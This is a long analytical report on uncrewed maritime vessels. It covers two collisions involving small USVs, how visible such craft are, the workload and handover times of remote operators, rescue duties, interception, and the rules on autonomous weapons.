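The pilot could presumably have steered the USV away, but had no camera picture to show that a yacht was coming, and an AIS display would not have shown it either. The software could not assess traffic or choose an avoiding manoeuvre, so the NTSB concluded that the USV had no proper lookout. NOAA had automated position-holding but had assigned nobody to keep a lookout. The working hold mode may have made this harder to notice, since a pilot checking the USV's position would have found it where it should be.

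Switching the cameras on would have helped only if someone or some software had monitored the images closely. If the USV could move at 3 knots, it would have needed about 32 seconds to get 50 metres out of the yacht's path. If the pilot needed another 60 seconds to notice and act, the alert had to come when the yacht was about 950 metres away. At that distance, a boat four metres wide covers about seven pixels in a wide-angle camera like NavEYE's, and waves would often hide it from a camera so close to the water. A pilot who glanced at the screen every few minutes would probably have missed it.

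The NTSB made six recommendations:

- NOAA should require its USVs to be perceptible to other boats in the area, test that they are, and monitor each one at a level "commensurate with the USV’s actual level of autonomy".
- SeaTrac should make the SP-48 easier to perceive, as far as practicable.
- The US Coast Guard should develop national standards for USVs' perceptibility, collision avoidance and navigational safety, and write them into federal regulations.

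The Coast Guard may take a while to issue guidance. According to the NTSB passage that Swanson quotes, it drafted a circular of best practices in September 2020 and began drafting a formal instruction in July 2021, but had published neither when the NTSB's report came out. In the meantime, it relies partly on operators to report their plans. Marine Technology News' *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* reports that the Coast Guard had found several uncrewed craft working in or near major West Coast port approaches without coordinating with the local Captain of the Port, the officer responsible for safety there. The Coast Guard strongly recommends that operators notify that officer as early as practicable, according to Maritime Professional's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels*. Such a warning helps ships that receive it but may never reach recreational boaters.

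The Coast Guard's platforms on the Great Lakes have more protection. From April to November 2026, the Coast Guard evaluated six 33-foot Saildrone Voyagers there, each with radar, AIS and a camera. Human operators in control centres across three time zones piloted them around the clock, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026). Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Coast Guard sail drones coming to Lake Erie this summer* (2026) reported that the vessels also had collision-avoidance software and a bright orange sail. This arrangement fills each of the gaps on the SP-48. It is hard to judge how well it worked without figures for close encounters or for how often the operators had to take over.

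### X18 and Iceni Legend

A similar collision happened in the North Sea thirteen months after the one on Lake Erie. At 12:13 on 19 September 2025, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend hit the survey USV X18 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe, England. These details come from the September 2026 interim report by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB).

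Iceni Legend, 22.4 metres long, was taking people to a turbine, with six aboard including three crew, when it collided with X18. X18 was 4.58 metres long, weighed 840 kilograms and was surveying underwater for its owner, Xocean. The collision holed or cracked Iceni Legend's port bow, letting in water, but the vessel returned to port without help. X18 sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck. No one was hurt.

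MAIB has not yet published the causes of the collision. It had completed its investigation by September 2026 (Mason, 2026, *MAIB completes CTV and USV collision probe*) but still had to send a draft report to those involved for a 30-day consultation. In late November, its featured publications did not include a final report.

Glare is one possible cause. MAIB lists clear skies and a sun "low in the sky", although the sun is almost 40 degrees above the horizon shortly after noon at that latitude and time of year. It could still have dazzled a crew heading roughly south. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* probably describes the same accident, but does not name the vessels. In that account, the transfer vessel was heading into the sun's reflection and its crew did not see the low USV.

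CHIRP mainly blamed the crew's lookout, because it thought they had relied too much on their eyes and should have slowed down and checked radar and AIS. That is reasonable advice, but CHIRP did not discuss what the USV's operators saw or did. The final report needs to establish whether anyone was watching X18's surroundings, whether its AIS signal appeared on Iceni Legend's display, and whether X18 could have moved in time. Until then, we know that a crewed vessel can run over a small USV in clear weather, but not whether X18 lacked a lookout, as the SP-48 did.

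### Making small platforms visible to others

Small platforms depend heavily on other vessels to avoid them, because many are too slow to get out of the way. They are also hard to see. A person with normal eyesight can resolve detail about a sixtieth of a degree across, which is the apparent size of a foot of hull at about one kilometre. A boat at 20 knots covers that distance in 100 seconds. In three-foot waves, a crew not expecting a USV would notice it much later.

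| Measure | Whom it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tall mast, flag or bright sail | Anyone looking that way | Glare, fog, darkness |
| Light | Anyone looking that way | Bright sunshine, fog |
| AIS transmitter | Crews with a receiver switched on | Many small boats have none |
| Radar reflector | Crews using radar | Waves hide a reflector mounted too low |
| Horn | People close by | Engine noise at speed |

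Only the visual measures had much chance of alerting the yacht on Lake Erie. The electronic ones could make more difference in a wind farm, where professional crews have radar and AIS. After a Coast Guard cutter and a 23-foot boat collided off Puerto Rico in 2022, the NTSB encouraged owners of small crewed boats to fit radar reflectors and simple AIS transponders (*Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat*). The same equipment suits USVs of that size.

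COLREG normally requires a vessel whose survey work restricts its ability to manoeuvre to show special lights and shapes so that others know to keep clear, but vessels under 12 metres are exempt unless they are engaged in diving operations. Even a crew that sees a small survey USV may therefore not realise that it will stay on its survey line.

The tests that the NTSB wants from NOAA should use boats typical of the area, at their usual speed, with operators who do not know where the platform is. The testers could record the distance at which each operator first notices it. If a boat at 20 knots needs 30 seconds to react and turn, its operator has to notice the platform from at least 310 metres away, even in glare and waves.

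### How much monitoring is enough

The word "actual" in the NTSB's recommendation matters because a platform may have good collision-avoidance software that does not run in hold mode, or that detects boats but not shallow water. The operator has to cover whatever the software is not doing at that moment, so the amount of monitoring should change with the mode. Software could enforce part of this by blocking hold mode in a busy area while the cameras are off.

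Where a person has to keep the lookout, the longest safe gap between looks is

gap = detection range / closing speed − time to manoeuvre − operator response time

The table applies this to a platform meeting a boat head-on at 20 knots. It assumes an attentive operator can detect the boat at one nautical mile, which is optimistic for a small camera, and needs 60 seconds to respond.

| Platform | Time from detection to collision | Time to manoeuvre | Longest gap between looks |
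|---|---|---|---|
| Survey boat at 4 knots | 150 s | 25 s | 65 s |
| Patrol boat at 15 knots | 103 s | 20 s | 23 s |
| Patrol boat at 30 knots | 72 s | 20 s | None; 8 s too late |

A drifting float is not in the table because it cannot steer, so watching it minute by minute would achieve nothing. If it surfaces for an hour every ten days, it is exposed to boats only 0.4% of the time, and it is usually too light to do much damage. Its team needs to check its position and drift forecast each time it surfaces. For example, a float 30 nautical miles from a harbour approach and drifting towards it at a quarter of a knot will arrive in five days, halfway through its next cycle, so the team has to change its depth or arrange a recovery before it dives again.

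When the slow survey boat works among recreational boats, someone must watch continuously unless it has detection software that has proved reliable on the small craft found there. With that software, the operator can wait for alerts. Without it, a look every minute is theoretically enough, but no one can keep that up for hours while also checking survey data. Far offshore, where radar might pick up a large ship at six nautical miles, the same calculation allows more than 13 minutes between looks.

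At 30 knots, the patrol boat cannot rely on even an attentive remote operator to avoid small craft. Software on board has to detect them and start the avoiding manoeuvre, while the operator supervises and can intervene. If the software fails or leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the boat should slow down at once, without waiting for the operator. Even at 15 knots, a gap of 23 seconds requires an operator with no other tasks.

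## Supervision from shore: handover, workload and the number of vessels

A remote operator has more time to react with most vessels than with the 30-knot patrol boat. But the operator may be watching several vessels, may have seen nothing unusual for hours, and has to make sense of an emergency from a few screens.

### A shift in a remote operations centre

Massterly has an ROC in Horten, Norway, for Yara Birkeland and the two ASKO ships. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) wrote that displays like those in Horten can give a clear overview while all is calm, but may show too much once things go wrong and the operator's attention narrows to one problem.

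Choosing what to display is difficult. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019), a master's thesis written at the Dutch research institute MARIN, reports that when researchers asked six bridge officers in 2014 what they would need to know ashore, the answers came to 165 pieces of information. Supervising six ships would then involve 990 pieces of information.

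MUNIN, an early European project on uncrewed ships, proposed that an operator with six ships give each in turn five minutes of active attention, then passively watch them all for half an hour. Each ship would go up to 55 minutes without close attention, so the operator would depend on alerts during that time. Arholm noted that MUNIN's report did not explain how the project had arrived at six ships or tested the routine, and that it marked the results as inconclusive.

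The adopted text of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) has a chapter on alerts. Where practicable, each situation should trigger only one alert, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose a response. Its sound should direct the operator to the station that controls the function concerned. A station for several ships should sort alerts by ship and let the operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague.

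The Code calls for a new operator to have enough time at a change of watch to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship before taking responsibility. If the briefing takes three minutes per ship, handing over six ships takes 18 minutes, during which someone has to keep supervising them. A centre can stagger its shifts so that its operators don't all change over at once.

Control may also pass between stations or centres during a watch. The two stations must first synchronise their information about the ship. A new master needs the same preparation, and each ship can have only one responsible master at a time.

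A remote operator may steer the vessel directly or supervise the software ("on the loop"). For ferries, Man and Persson describe the move ashore as a shift from direct control towards supervision. The danger comes largely from switching between the two. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 studies and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

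### From the alert to the turn

Suppose the software on a ship at 12 knots raises an alert because it cannot find an acceptable avoiding manoeuvre. The times below are assumptions for an operator who is at the desk but busy with another ship.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator hears the alert and turns to the right display | 15 s |
| Understand | The operator checks the traffic, the chart, the weather and what the software is doing | 90 s |
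| Decide | The operator chooses a turn | 20 s |
| Send | The operator enters the new course, and the command crosses the satellite link | 10 s |
| Vessel responds | The ship turns and steadies on the new course | 60 s |

The ship covers about 0.65 nautical miles in these 195 seconds. The first four steps take 135 seconds, but the operator response time used for planning has to allow for a slower operator in worse conditions. The duration of the last step depends on the ship.

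The best figures for the first two steps at sea come from crewed ships. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 masters about being called to the bridge. Such a call resembles a handover from software, because the master arrives without knowing what is wrong. The masters said that in an emergency they would need 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation. Nine said five minutes, in which a ship at 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles, and the longest answer was ten minutes. The masters' experience made almost no difference to their answers.

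For their most stressful call, the masters recalled having 8.1 minutes on average and needing 3.1 of them, which left five minutes to decide and manoeuvre. These times were not measured, and they include the walk to the bridge.

A remote operator doesn't have to walk to the bridge, but also loses the briefing from the officer on watch. The masters rated that briefing effective in 27 of the 37 most stressful cases. They rated the bridge's alarms and messages effective in only 18 and ineffective in 11. On a ship with nobody aboard, the operator has to rely on alarms and displays for what the officer would have explained, and may spend the time saved by not walking on working out the situation from the screen.

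Porathe asked whether designers should allow six seconds or six minutes for a handover, and thought minutes more likely for someone who has been busy with another vessel. The MASS Code calls for "ample time" but gives no figure.

### Why reliable software is hard to supervise

Under the Code, operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions. Reliable software makes it harder to stay prepared because operators rarely have to take over. If the software needs an operator to take over once every 2,000 hours, and an operator watches one ship for 1,600 hours a year, that operator will take over less than once a year. If an upgrade makes the software ten times as reliable, the operator will take over about once every 12 years, probably in a situation too unusual for the software to handle.

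Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A person who only watches gradually loses track of what is happening, and over the years loses the skill to do the job. Arholm summarised several experiments that show parts of it:

- In 1950, Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that occasionally skipped a second. Their performance dropped sharply after half an hour.
- May, Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1993 that the more reliable the automation was, the less often people detected its failures.
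- Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people an imperfect decision aid for a simulated flight task in 1999 and trained them not to trust it completely. They still relied on it when it was wrong, and did worse overall than people without it.
- In a maritime study of 12 people by Pazouki and colleagues in 2018, all but one of those without special training missed an automation failure that set off no alarm.

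Most of these studies used laboratory tasks, and the maritime study was very small. But their results are consistent, and the flight result suggests that warning operators about over-reliance is not enough.

A Norwegian simulator experiment had more mixed results. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had 32 people, some navigators and others gamers, supervise either one vessel or three. The participants watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes, with or without a decision support system, and then had 20 or 60 seconds to intervene. Each participant first dealt with a problem that the automation had detected and handed over, and later with one that they had to detect themselves.

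The length of the wait affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. This is mildly reassuring, but half an hour in a simulator, where people expect something to happen, is weak evidence of how they would perform in the sixth hour of a night shift. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall. This is somewhat at odds with the Code's requirement that remote operators be qualified to at least the standard for seafarers, but a short intervention tests little of what a navigator knows.

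### Watching one vessel, three or six

In the same experiment, people performed worse with three vessels than with one, with 20 seconds than with 60, and without the decision support than with it. Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, so each combination had only one participant. The experiment therefore shows the average effect of each factor much better than it shows whether, say, having three vessels instead of one matters more when time is short.

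Arholm tested a wider range of vessel numbers with fewer people. Thirteen men monitored one, three or six vessels through four simulated scenarios. The first scenario had no incident, so that they would come to trust the automation. Those with three or six vessels reported a poorer grasp of the situation and a higher workload than those with one. Each group had only about four people, and they used the first version of MARIN's interface, which Arholm judged inadequate for more than one vessel. With a better display, one person might be able to monitor more vessels.

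Neither experiment can set a limit. They do suggest that the extra load begins well before six.

### How often two vessels need help at once

Suppose an operator has six vessels and each needs a human twice a day for ten minutes. That is 20 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so the chance p that a given vessel needs help at any moment is 1/72, or 1.4%. If the needs are independent, the chance that two or more vessels need help together is one minus the chances that none does and that exactly one does:

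1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p(1 − p)⁵ = 0.28%

That is four minutes a day. Each clash lasts about five minutes on average, so even this small total means about four clashes every five days.

| Vessels | Total help needed per day | Two or more at once | New calls that arrive during another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 min | Never | None |
| 3 | 1 h | 0.8 min a day | About one every six days |
| 6 | 2 h | 4 min a day | Nearly six a week |
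| 12 | 4 h | 17 min a day | More than three a day |

Going from three vessels to six doubles the work but produces about five times as many clashes.

The assumption that vessels need help independently is weak, because vessels in the same region meet the same weather. Suppose bad weather affects all six for 2% of the time, about a week a year, and each then needs help a quarter of the time. Suppose also that they need help slightly less often in fair weather, so that the yearly average per vessel is unchanged. Two or more vessels now need help at once about 1% of the time, almost four times as often as before, and nearly nine-tenths of that time falls in the week of bad weather. During that week, at least two need help 47% of the time and at least three 17% of the time, so even a second operator would not always be enough.

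Traffic has a similar effect if six ferries all leave at eight in the morning. Failures of shared equipment are worse. If a satellite outage cuts off all six vessels, they may all need checking when the link returns, and at ten minutes each, the last one waits 50 minutes. A faulty software update could also stop the whole fleet at once.

### For and against sharing an operator

The obvious argument for sharing a shore desk between ships is that it saves money. Staffing a desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five people working 35 hours each. Six ships with a desk each would need 29 people, compared with five for one shared desk.

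Sharing an operator among several ships also gives the operator more to do. In the example above, a single ship needs help for only 20 minutes a day. Arholm cites research by Young and Stanton that too little work reduces attention, and thinks underload may be a bigger concern than overload because it is harder to detect. An operator with more ships also gets more practice at taking over.

The case against having one operator supervise several ships rests on the simulator results and the clashes. An operator who switches to another ship has to reassess its traffic, weather and faults, and could send an order meant for one ship to another. Companies also save the most when they assign the most ships to each person, so there will be commercial pressure to base staffing on an ordinary day.

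The most important factor is whether the second ship can wait. A five-minute delay is usually harmless in mid-ocean with no traffic nearby, but it may not be in a port approach. Porathe describes a plan along these lines from MUNIN, in which one operator would supervise six ships on the open ocean, fewer in complex waters and probably one during mooring. This is more sensible than a fixed ratio, though there is still no good evidence for the figure of six.

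The MASS Code sets no ratio either, but IMO notes that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the assumptions behind the approval. Each ship needs its own safe manning document. A centre with several ships also needs a master plan for watchkeeping, which every flag state that issued one of those documents must approve. The staffing has to cover fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation.

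### Better alerts and earlier warning

Several remedies could make shore supervision safer, but they address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it could improve | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Better alerts | Noticing the problem and finding the right ship | Problems that the software has not detected |
| Predicting trouble | The time available for every step | Sudden failures, such as an engine trip |
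| Explanations | Understanding and deciding | A deadline too short for reading |
| Periodic active control | Skill and attention | Several ships needing help at once |
| Staffing for the worst case | Several ships needing help at once | An operator who misjudges the situation |

The cruise ship Viking Sky shows how alerts can fail. Porathe recounts that low-oil alarms went off 18 times on its four generators between 5 and 9 a.m. on 23 March 2019. Staff in the engine control room acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off Hustadvika, the automation shut the generators down because of low oil, and the ship lost all propulsion with 1,373 people aboard. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restored power.

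A single alert that the ship could lose all its generators in heavy seas would have been harder to ignore than eighteen brief alarms about oil levels, which are easy to dismiss one by one. Porathe also argued that the crew should have been able to defer the shutdown, since sheltered water was only half an hour away.

Porathe proposed a screen for remote operators that appears with the alarm and shows only the most critical information: the problem, a countdown to when the software acts by itself, the weather, the software's own analysis and the alternatives. The countdown is a good idea because it lets the operator judge whether there is time to study the situation. The screen is only a concept, though, and Porathe acknowledged that it works only if the software has interpreted the situation correctly. The nearest experimental support comes from Veitch and colleagues, who found that performance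 was worse without decision support.

The same experiment supports earlier warning, because people did better with 60 seconds than with 20. Masters most often named calls in collision cases as their most stressful, so Wróbel and colleagues suspected that officers had made many of these calls too late. Software could help by forecasting, for example, that a ship will meet dense traffic in 20 minutes.

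Longer-range forecasts are less certain and produce more false alerts. If the six vessels in the example raise one false alert for every real one, and each takes ten minutes to check, clashes rise from 0.8 to about three a day. A designer could put uncertain forecasts on a list for the operator to read when free, and sound an alert only when the deadline is close.

### Explaining the software's choice

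An operator can check a proposed manoeuvre faster if the display shows what the software has detected and why it chose that manoeuvre. Researchers call this transparency. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. This experiment is the strongest of those on explanations described here. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload, and concludes that transparency is an important condition for safe supervision. But interpreting a display is only part of a takeover, because the operator must also send a command in time.

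Jose and colleagues went further with contrastive explanations, which give the reason for choosing one manoeuvre over another. Their software compares the scores of the two manoeuvres term by term and generates a short text about the term on which the proposed one has the largest advantage. In the crossing worked out earlier, it might justify turning to starboard rather than holding course by citing the passing distance, which is 1.58 nautical miles instead of zero. It might justify turning to starboard rather than to port by citing the rule on crossing vessels.

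The method uses only the terms on which the proposal does better. In the second comparison, the explanation would leave out that the port turn passes slightly wider, at 1.77 miles. That keeps it short, but an operator who is supposed to catch mistakes also needs the arguments against the proposal.

Four experienced officers each watched four simulated encounters and accepted 12 of the 16 proposed manoeuvres. They rated the explanations as useful but were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and their answers suggested a higher workload. One ignored the explanation in a simple encounter because the track on the chart was clear enough. In an encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of the four rejected the proposal because they wanted to talk to the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that broke a rule. The officers could pause and rewind the video, and there was no comparison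 group without explanations, so the study cannot show whether explanations make a takeover faster or better. The results do reasonably support displaying explanations on request.

Seafarers are cautious about AI advice. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, put two collision-avoidance scenarios to seafarers and nautical students, 66 of whom completed the survey. Most disagreed that the software assistant was unreliable or deceptive, but they were neutral on positive statements about trusting it. Trust was not clearly related to age or experience. Few changed their intended action after seeing the assistant's advice. In written answers, some feared that officers would stop thinking for themselves and that juniors would never learn to judge traffic.

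The flight experiment by Skitka's team suggests that this caution may not last on a real night watch. The survey could not test this, because the assistant's decision was always correct. Jose's software had perfect information about the other vessels' positions. Neither study therefore tested whether an explanation helps a person notice that the software is wrong, which is the most important use of an explanation.

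### Practice and spare operators

An operator who regularly steers a ship, even when the software could do it, should lose less skill. A centre could have each operator take one ship through a quiet stretch of water every shift, or practise handling failures in a simulator. Porathe suggested mixing port entries and narrow passages with open-ocean watches over a working day, so that operators alternate between busy and quiet periods. The idea is plausible, but Porathe did not test it. The Code also calls for duties that keep operators attentive. Taking control from software that is working well, for practice, adds handovers, which carry their own risk, so this practice is best done in open water with plenty of time.

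Porathe doubted that operators who had lost their ship-handling skills could steer entirely by hand. Giving the ship a heading and speed, or dragging a waypoint on the chart, may be safer, because an operator could learn these simpler controls well enough to use them under pressure.

None of this provides a second operator in a storm. Ramidi (2026) argued in an opinion article, *The MASS Code*, that companies should staff their centres for the worst demand they can credibly expect, because weather, traffic and technical failures can affect several ships at once. The article offers no data, but the arithmetic above supports the argument, since the six vessels need 1.5 operators on average in the bad week, and often more.

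Companies can prepare for some of these peaks. They can space out port arrivals, and a forecast gives them days to call in more staff or delay a departure. An outage comes without warning, so spare operators have to be in the building already. Each spare operator should follow one or two ships from the start of the shift, because understanding the situation is the slowest step in taking over an unfamiliar vessel during an emergency.

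Ramidi also wanted owners, while the Code is voluntary, to record near misses, false alarms, communications outages and how often people intervene. If they record the time of each intervention too, a company can check how often its ships need help at the same time and replace the assumed two calls a day with its own figures.

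## Distress, interception and weapons: decisions that put lives at stake

A remote operator watching six ships may receive a distress call from another vessel. Someone then has to decide whether to divert one of the six, and people can die if that decision is wrong or late. Coast guards and navies may also have to decide whether to stop a vessel by force.

### The master's duty to assist

Halog notes in *(No) Help in Sight* that the salvage convention of 1910 already bound masters to assist anyone in danger of being lost at sea, "even though an enemy". Article 98 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea now requires flag states to impose a similar duty on masters, unless it would put the ship or the people aboard in serious danger. The master must assist anyone found at sea in danger of being lost and, on learning that people elsewhere are in distress, must go to their rescue as fast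 as possible, as far as "may reasonably be expected".

SOLAS puts a similar duty directly on the master of any ship "in a position to be able to provide assistance", according to the Cranston Inquiry's *Legal Framework* (2025), a document from the British inquiry into a mass drowning in the Channel in 2021. Under the British version of the rule, *Duty on masters to assist persons in distress at sea*, a master need not go if the ship is unable to, or if the master considers it unreasonable or unnecessary in the special circumstances of the case.

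Someone has to judge whether such an exception applies. A crewless ship still has a human master, so the duty remains.

Software can still save time. Suppose a crewless ship is making 12 knots directly away from a sinking boat 6 nautical miles behind it. If the ship turns as soon as it receives the alert, it arrives in 30 minutes. If it carries on for ten minutes while the master considers the alert, it arrives 50 minutes after the alert. An owner could let the software turn the ship immediately, provided the route is safe, and let the master cancel the diversion. Cancelling after ten minutes would delay the ship's voyage by 20 minutes, which is minor compared with the benefit of reaching a real casualty 20 minutes sooner.

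### What a vessel with nobody aboard can do

| Task | What the vessel can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Receive radio alerts; find people with thermal cameras | Heads among waves; flares and arm signals that software does not recognise |
| Relay | Pass the alert and position to a rescue centre | False alerts, which a person has to check |
| Stand by | Light the scene, shelter a small boat from the waves, carry voices to and from shore | The ship may drift onto people, and its propellers can kill |
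| Bring people aboard | Lower a net, cradle or raft | Survivors may be too cold or badly hurt to help themselves |
| Carry people | Provide shelter, water, food and a link to the shore | Nobody aboard can treat the injured |

IMO's search and rescue convention defines rescue as retrieving people in distress, providing for their initial medical or other needs, and delivering them to a place of safety. Relaying an alert or standing by may help a great deal, but neither meets this definition.

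The MASS Code's chapter on search and rescue has four functional requirements:

- The master should comply with the SOLAS rules on assisting people in distress.
- The ship and its ROC should have a plan for that particular ship, so that the master can give assistance when obliged to.
- Rescue equipment on board should be safe to use whether or not a crew is present.
- People whom the ship retrieves should have safe accommodation until they reach a place of safety. They should also be able to communicate with the ROC.

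IMO set no minimum number of people that a ship must be able to accommodate, so a ship with shelter for six could meet a boat carrying sixty. It also set no sea state in which the equipment has to work. Equipment that works without a crew may still be useless to survivors. People in very cold water can lose the use of their hands within about ten minutes, so a ladder would not help someone the ship reaches after 30 minutes. A cradle that lifts a limp body would be better, but an operator ashore would need to see it clearly and be able to stop it.

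### Whether a vessel that cannot lift people meets the duty

Some legal scholars argue that uncrewed ships should be held to a lower standard for rescue. They reason that a rescue cannot "reasonably be expected" of a ship with nobody aboard to pull people out of the water or care for them, so it is enough for the ship to raise the alarm.

Halog's main reply is that the duty includes preparation. A flag state must take the measures needed to make assistance possible, and the rule would have no effect if an owner could escape it by building a ship with no means of rescue. Halog accepts that a ship with no crew cannot provide medical care, but argues that it can carry boarding devices and have an emergency space stocked with food, water and basic medical supplies. The main obstacle is therefore cost.

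In June 2025, IMO's safety committee decided that uncrewed MASS should be capable of assisting people in distress (Marine Link, *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities*, 2025). The draft Halog analysed listed crew-independent equipment and accommodation only as "expected performance", a level below the functional requirements. The adopted Code makes both of them functional requirements, which strengthens Halog's reading, although the Code is still voluntary.

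The argument for a lower standard wrongly equates a ship that happens to be unable to help with one whose owner chose to make it unable. Halog's reply seems right for a new cargo ship. Following it would reduce one of the savings that make crewless ships attractive, since the owner could leave out the living quarters but would still have to provide some shelter.

The argument works better for small craft. A survey boat under five metres long has no room for survivors and might capsize if several people tried to climb on. It can report their position, stay close and let a rescue centre speak to them, and probably no one could reasonably expect more. The operator should still assist until the rescue centre confirms that other help is sufficient.

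### From detection to interception

A patrol also begins with detecting another vessel, but the later steps can end in force against it.

| Step | What software can do | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Find vessels by radar, AIS and camera | Where to patrol, and for what purpose |
| Classify | Suggest the type of vessel | Whether its behaviour is suspicious |
| Track | Follow it and report its movements | Whether there is reason to keep following |
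| Intercept | Close on a vessel that is trying to get away | Whether the law allows a pursuit |
| Warn | Send a radio message or play a recorded order | Whether the crew has heard and understood |
| Use force | Select and fire at targets in some defensive systems | Whether force is lawful and necessary |

The Coast Guard's Saildrones on the Great Lakes worked mainly on the first three steps. The Watcher, a small interceptor that the American shipbuilder HII developed for the US Marine Corps, goes beyond those steps. Marine Link's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* reports that HII delivered two and tested them at sea in December 2025. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, judged the boat suited to the Navy's need for an interceptor. Such a boat would travel hundreds of miles by itself, loiter while watching for threats and then sprint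 "to interdict a noncooperative, maneuvering vessel". HII also advertises software that recognises and identifies other vessels.

This is good evidence that software can steer an interception, but the announcement contains no success rates or details of the encounters. It also does not specify what the boat would do on reaching its target or who would approve any use of force. An uncrewed boat can follow, film or block a vessel, but it cannot inspect documents or make an arrest, so those tasks still require a boarding team. Approaching at speed is dangerous even when no shots are fired, as in 2025, when a drone boat capsized its towboat off California.

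The law of the sea convention allows only warships, military aircraft and authorised, clearly marked government craft to carry out hot pursuit. It defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, and lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed boat can meet that definition. A state could avoid part of the problem by operating the boat from a crewed warship, with an officer there in command.

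Classification errors matter more as the response moves from observation to force. Suppose a patrol boat meets 5,000 small craft in a season, of which 10 are smugglers, and its software labels 99% of each group correctly. It will flag about 10 smugglers and 50 innocent boats, so five out of six flagged boats are innocent. That is acceptable if a flag only leads an operator to look at a picture, but it would be disastrous if a flag led directly to force.

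A warning should be a real attempt to get an answer. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that force should be a last resort, in a case about the tanker Saiga, which a Guinean patrol boat had fired on without first giving the required signals. Patrols normally begin with a visual or sound signal to stop, and may then fire across the bow. Software can carry out these steps and record them, but a boat that keeps going may have a broken radio, a deafening engine or a frightened crew. A person speaking to the crew through a loudspeaker has a better chance of finding out why the boat hasn't stopped.

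### Drone boats in war

Ukraine has attacked Russian warships with explosive drone boats since 2022. In early 2024 its military intelligence service published footage of the attack that sank the missile corvette Ivanovets, filmed by cameras on the boats. Operators steered such boats over video links, so they could see the target during the approach.

An IMO resolution of 21 May 2026 on attacks around the Strait of Hormuz also lists drone boats among the threats to merchant ships, along with missiles, aerial drones and sea mines. By then, according to the resolution, Iranian attacks had hit 38 merchant ships and killed at least 11 seafarers. IMO did not break these figures down by weapon or explain how the boats were controlled. Neither case is evidence that software has chosen a target at sea by itself.

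### The rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomy in weapon systems is the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that a person has selected.

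The rule does not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of human judgement suits every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for keeping this ambiguity.

The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it covers an interceptor that picks out and chases a boat by itself only if the interceptor is armed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole software-run chain, from detection to strike, as a weapon system. This makes sense at sea because, by the time an officer receives a request to fire, software may already have chosen which of fifty boats to follow and which pictures to show the officer.

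The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year. No new version seems to have been announced publicly, so the 2023 text is probably still the latest available to the public. The Pentagon has also disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

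Congress may set stricter and more specific terms. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the department would keep a register of failures and near misses. The bill also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It was not yet law in mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

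Australia's coalition partners word the principle in three different ways, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a British Ministry of Defence policy that covers the Royal Navy, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This wording is as flexible as the American directive's, but it calls for people to be involved, whereas the directive calls for a design that allows them to exercise judgement.

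The day after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua's account was broader and vaguer. It said Xi had called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

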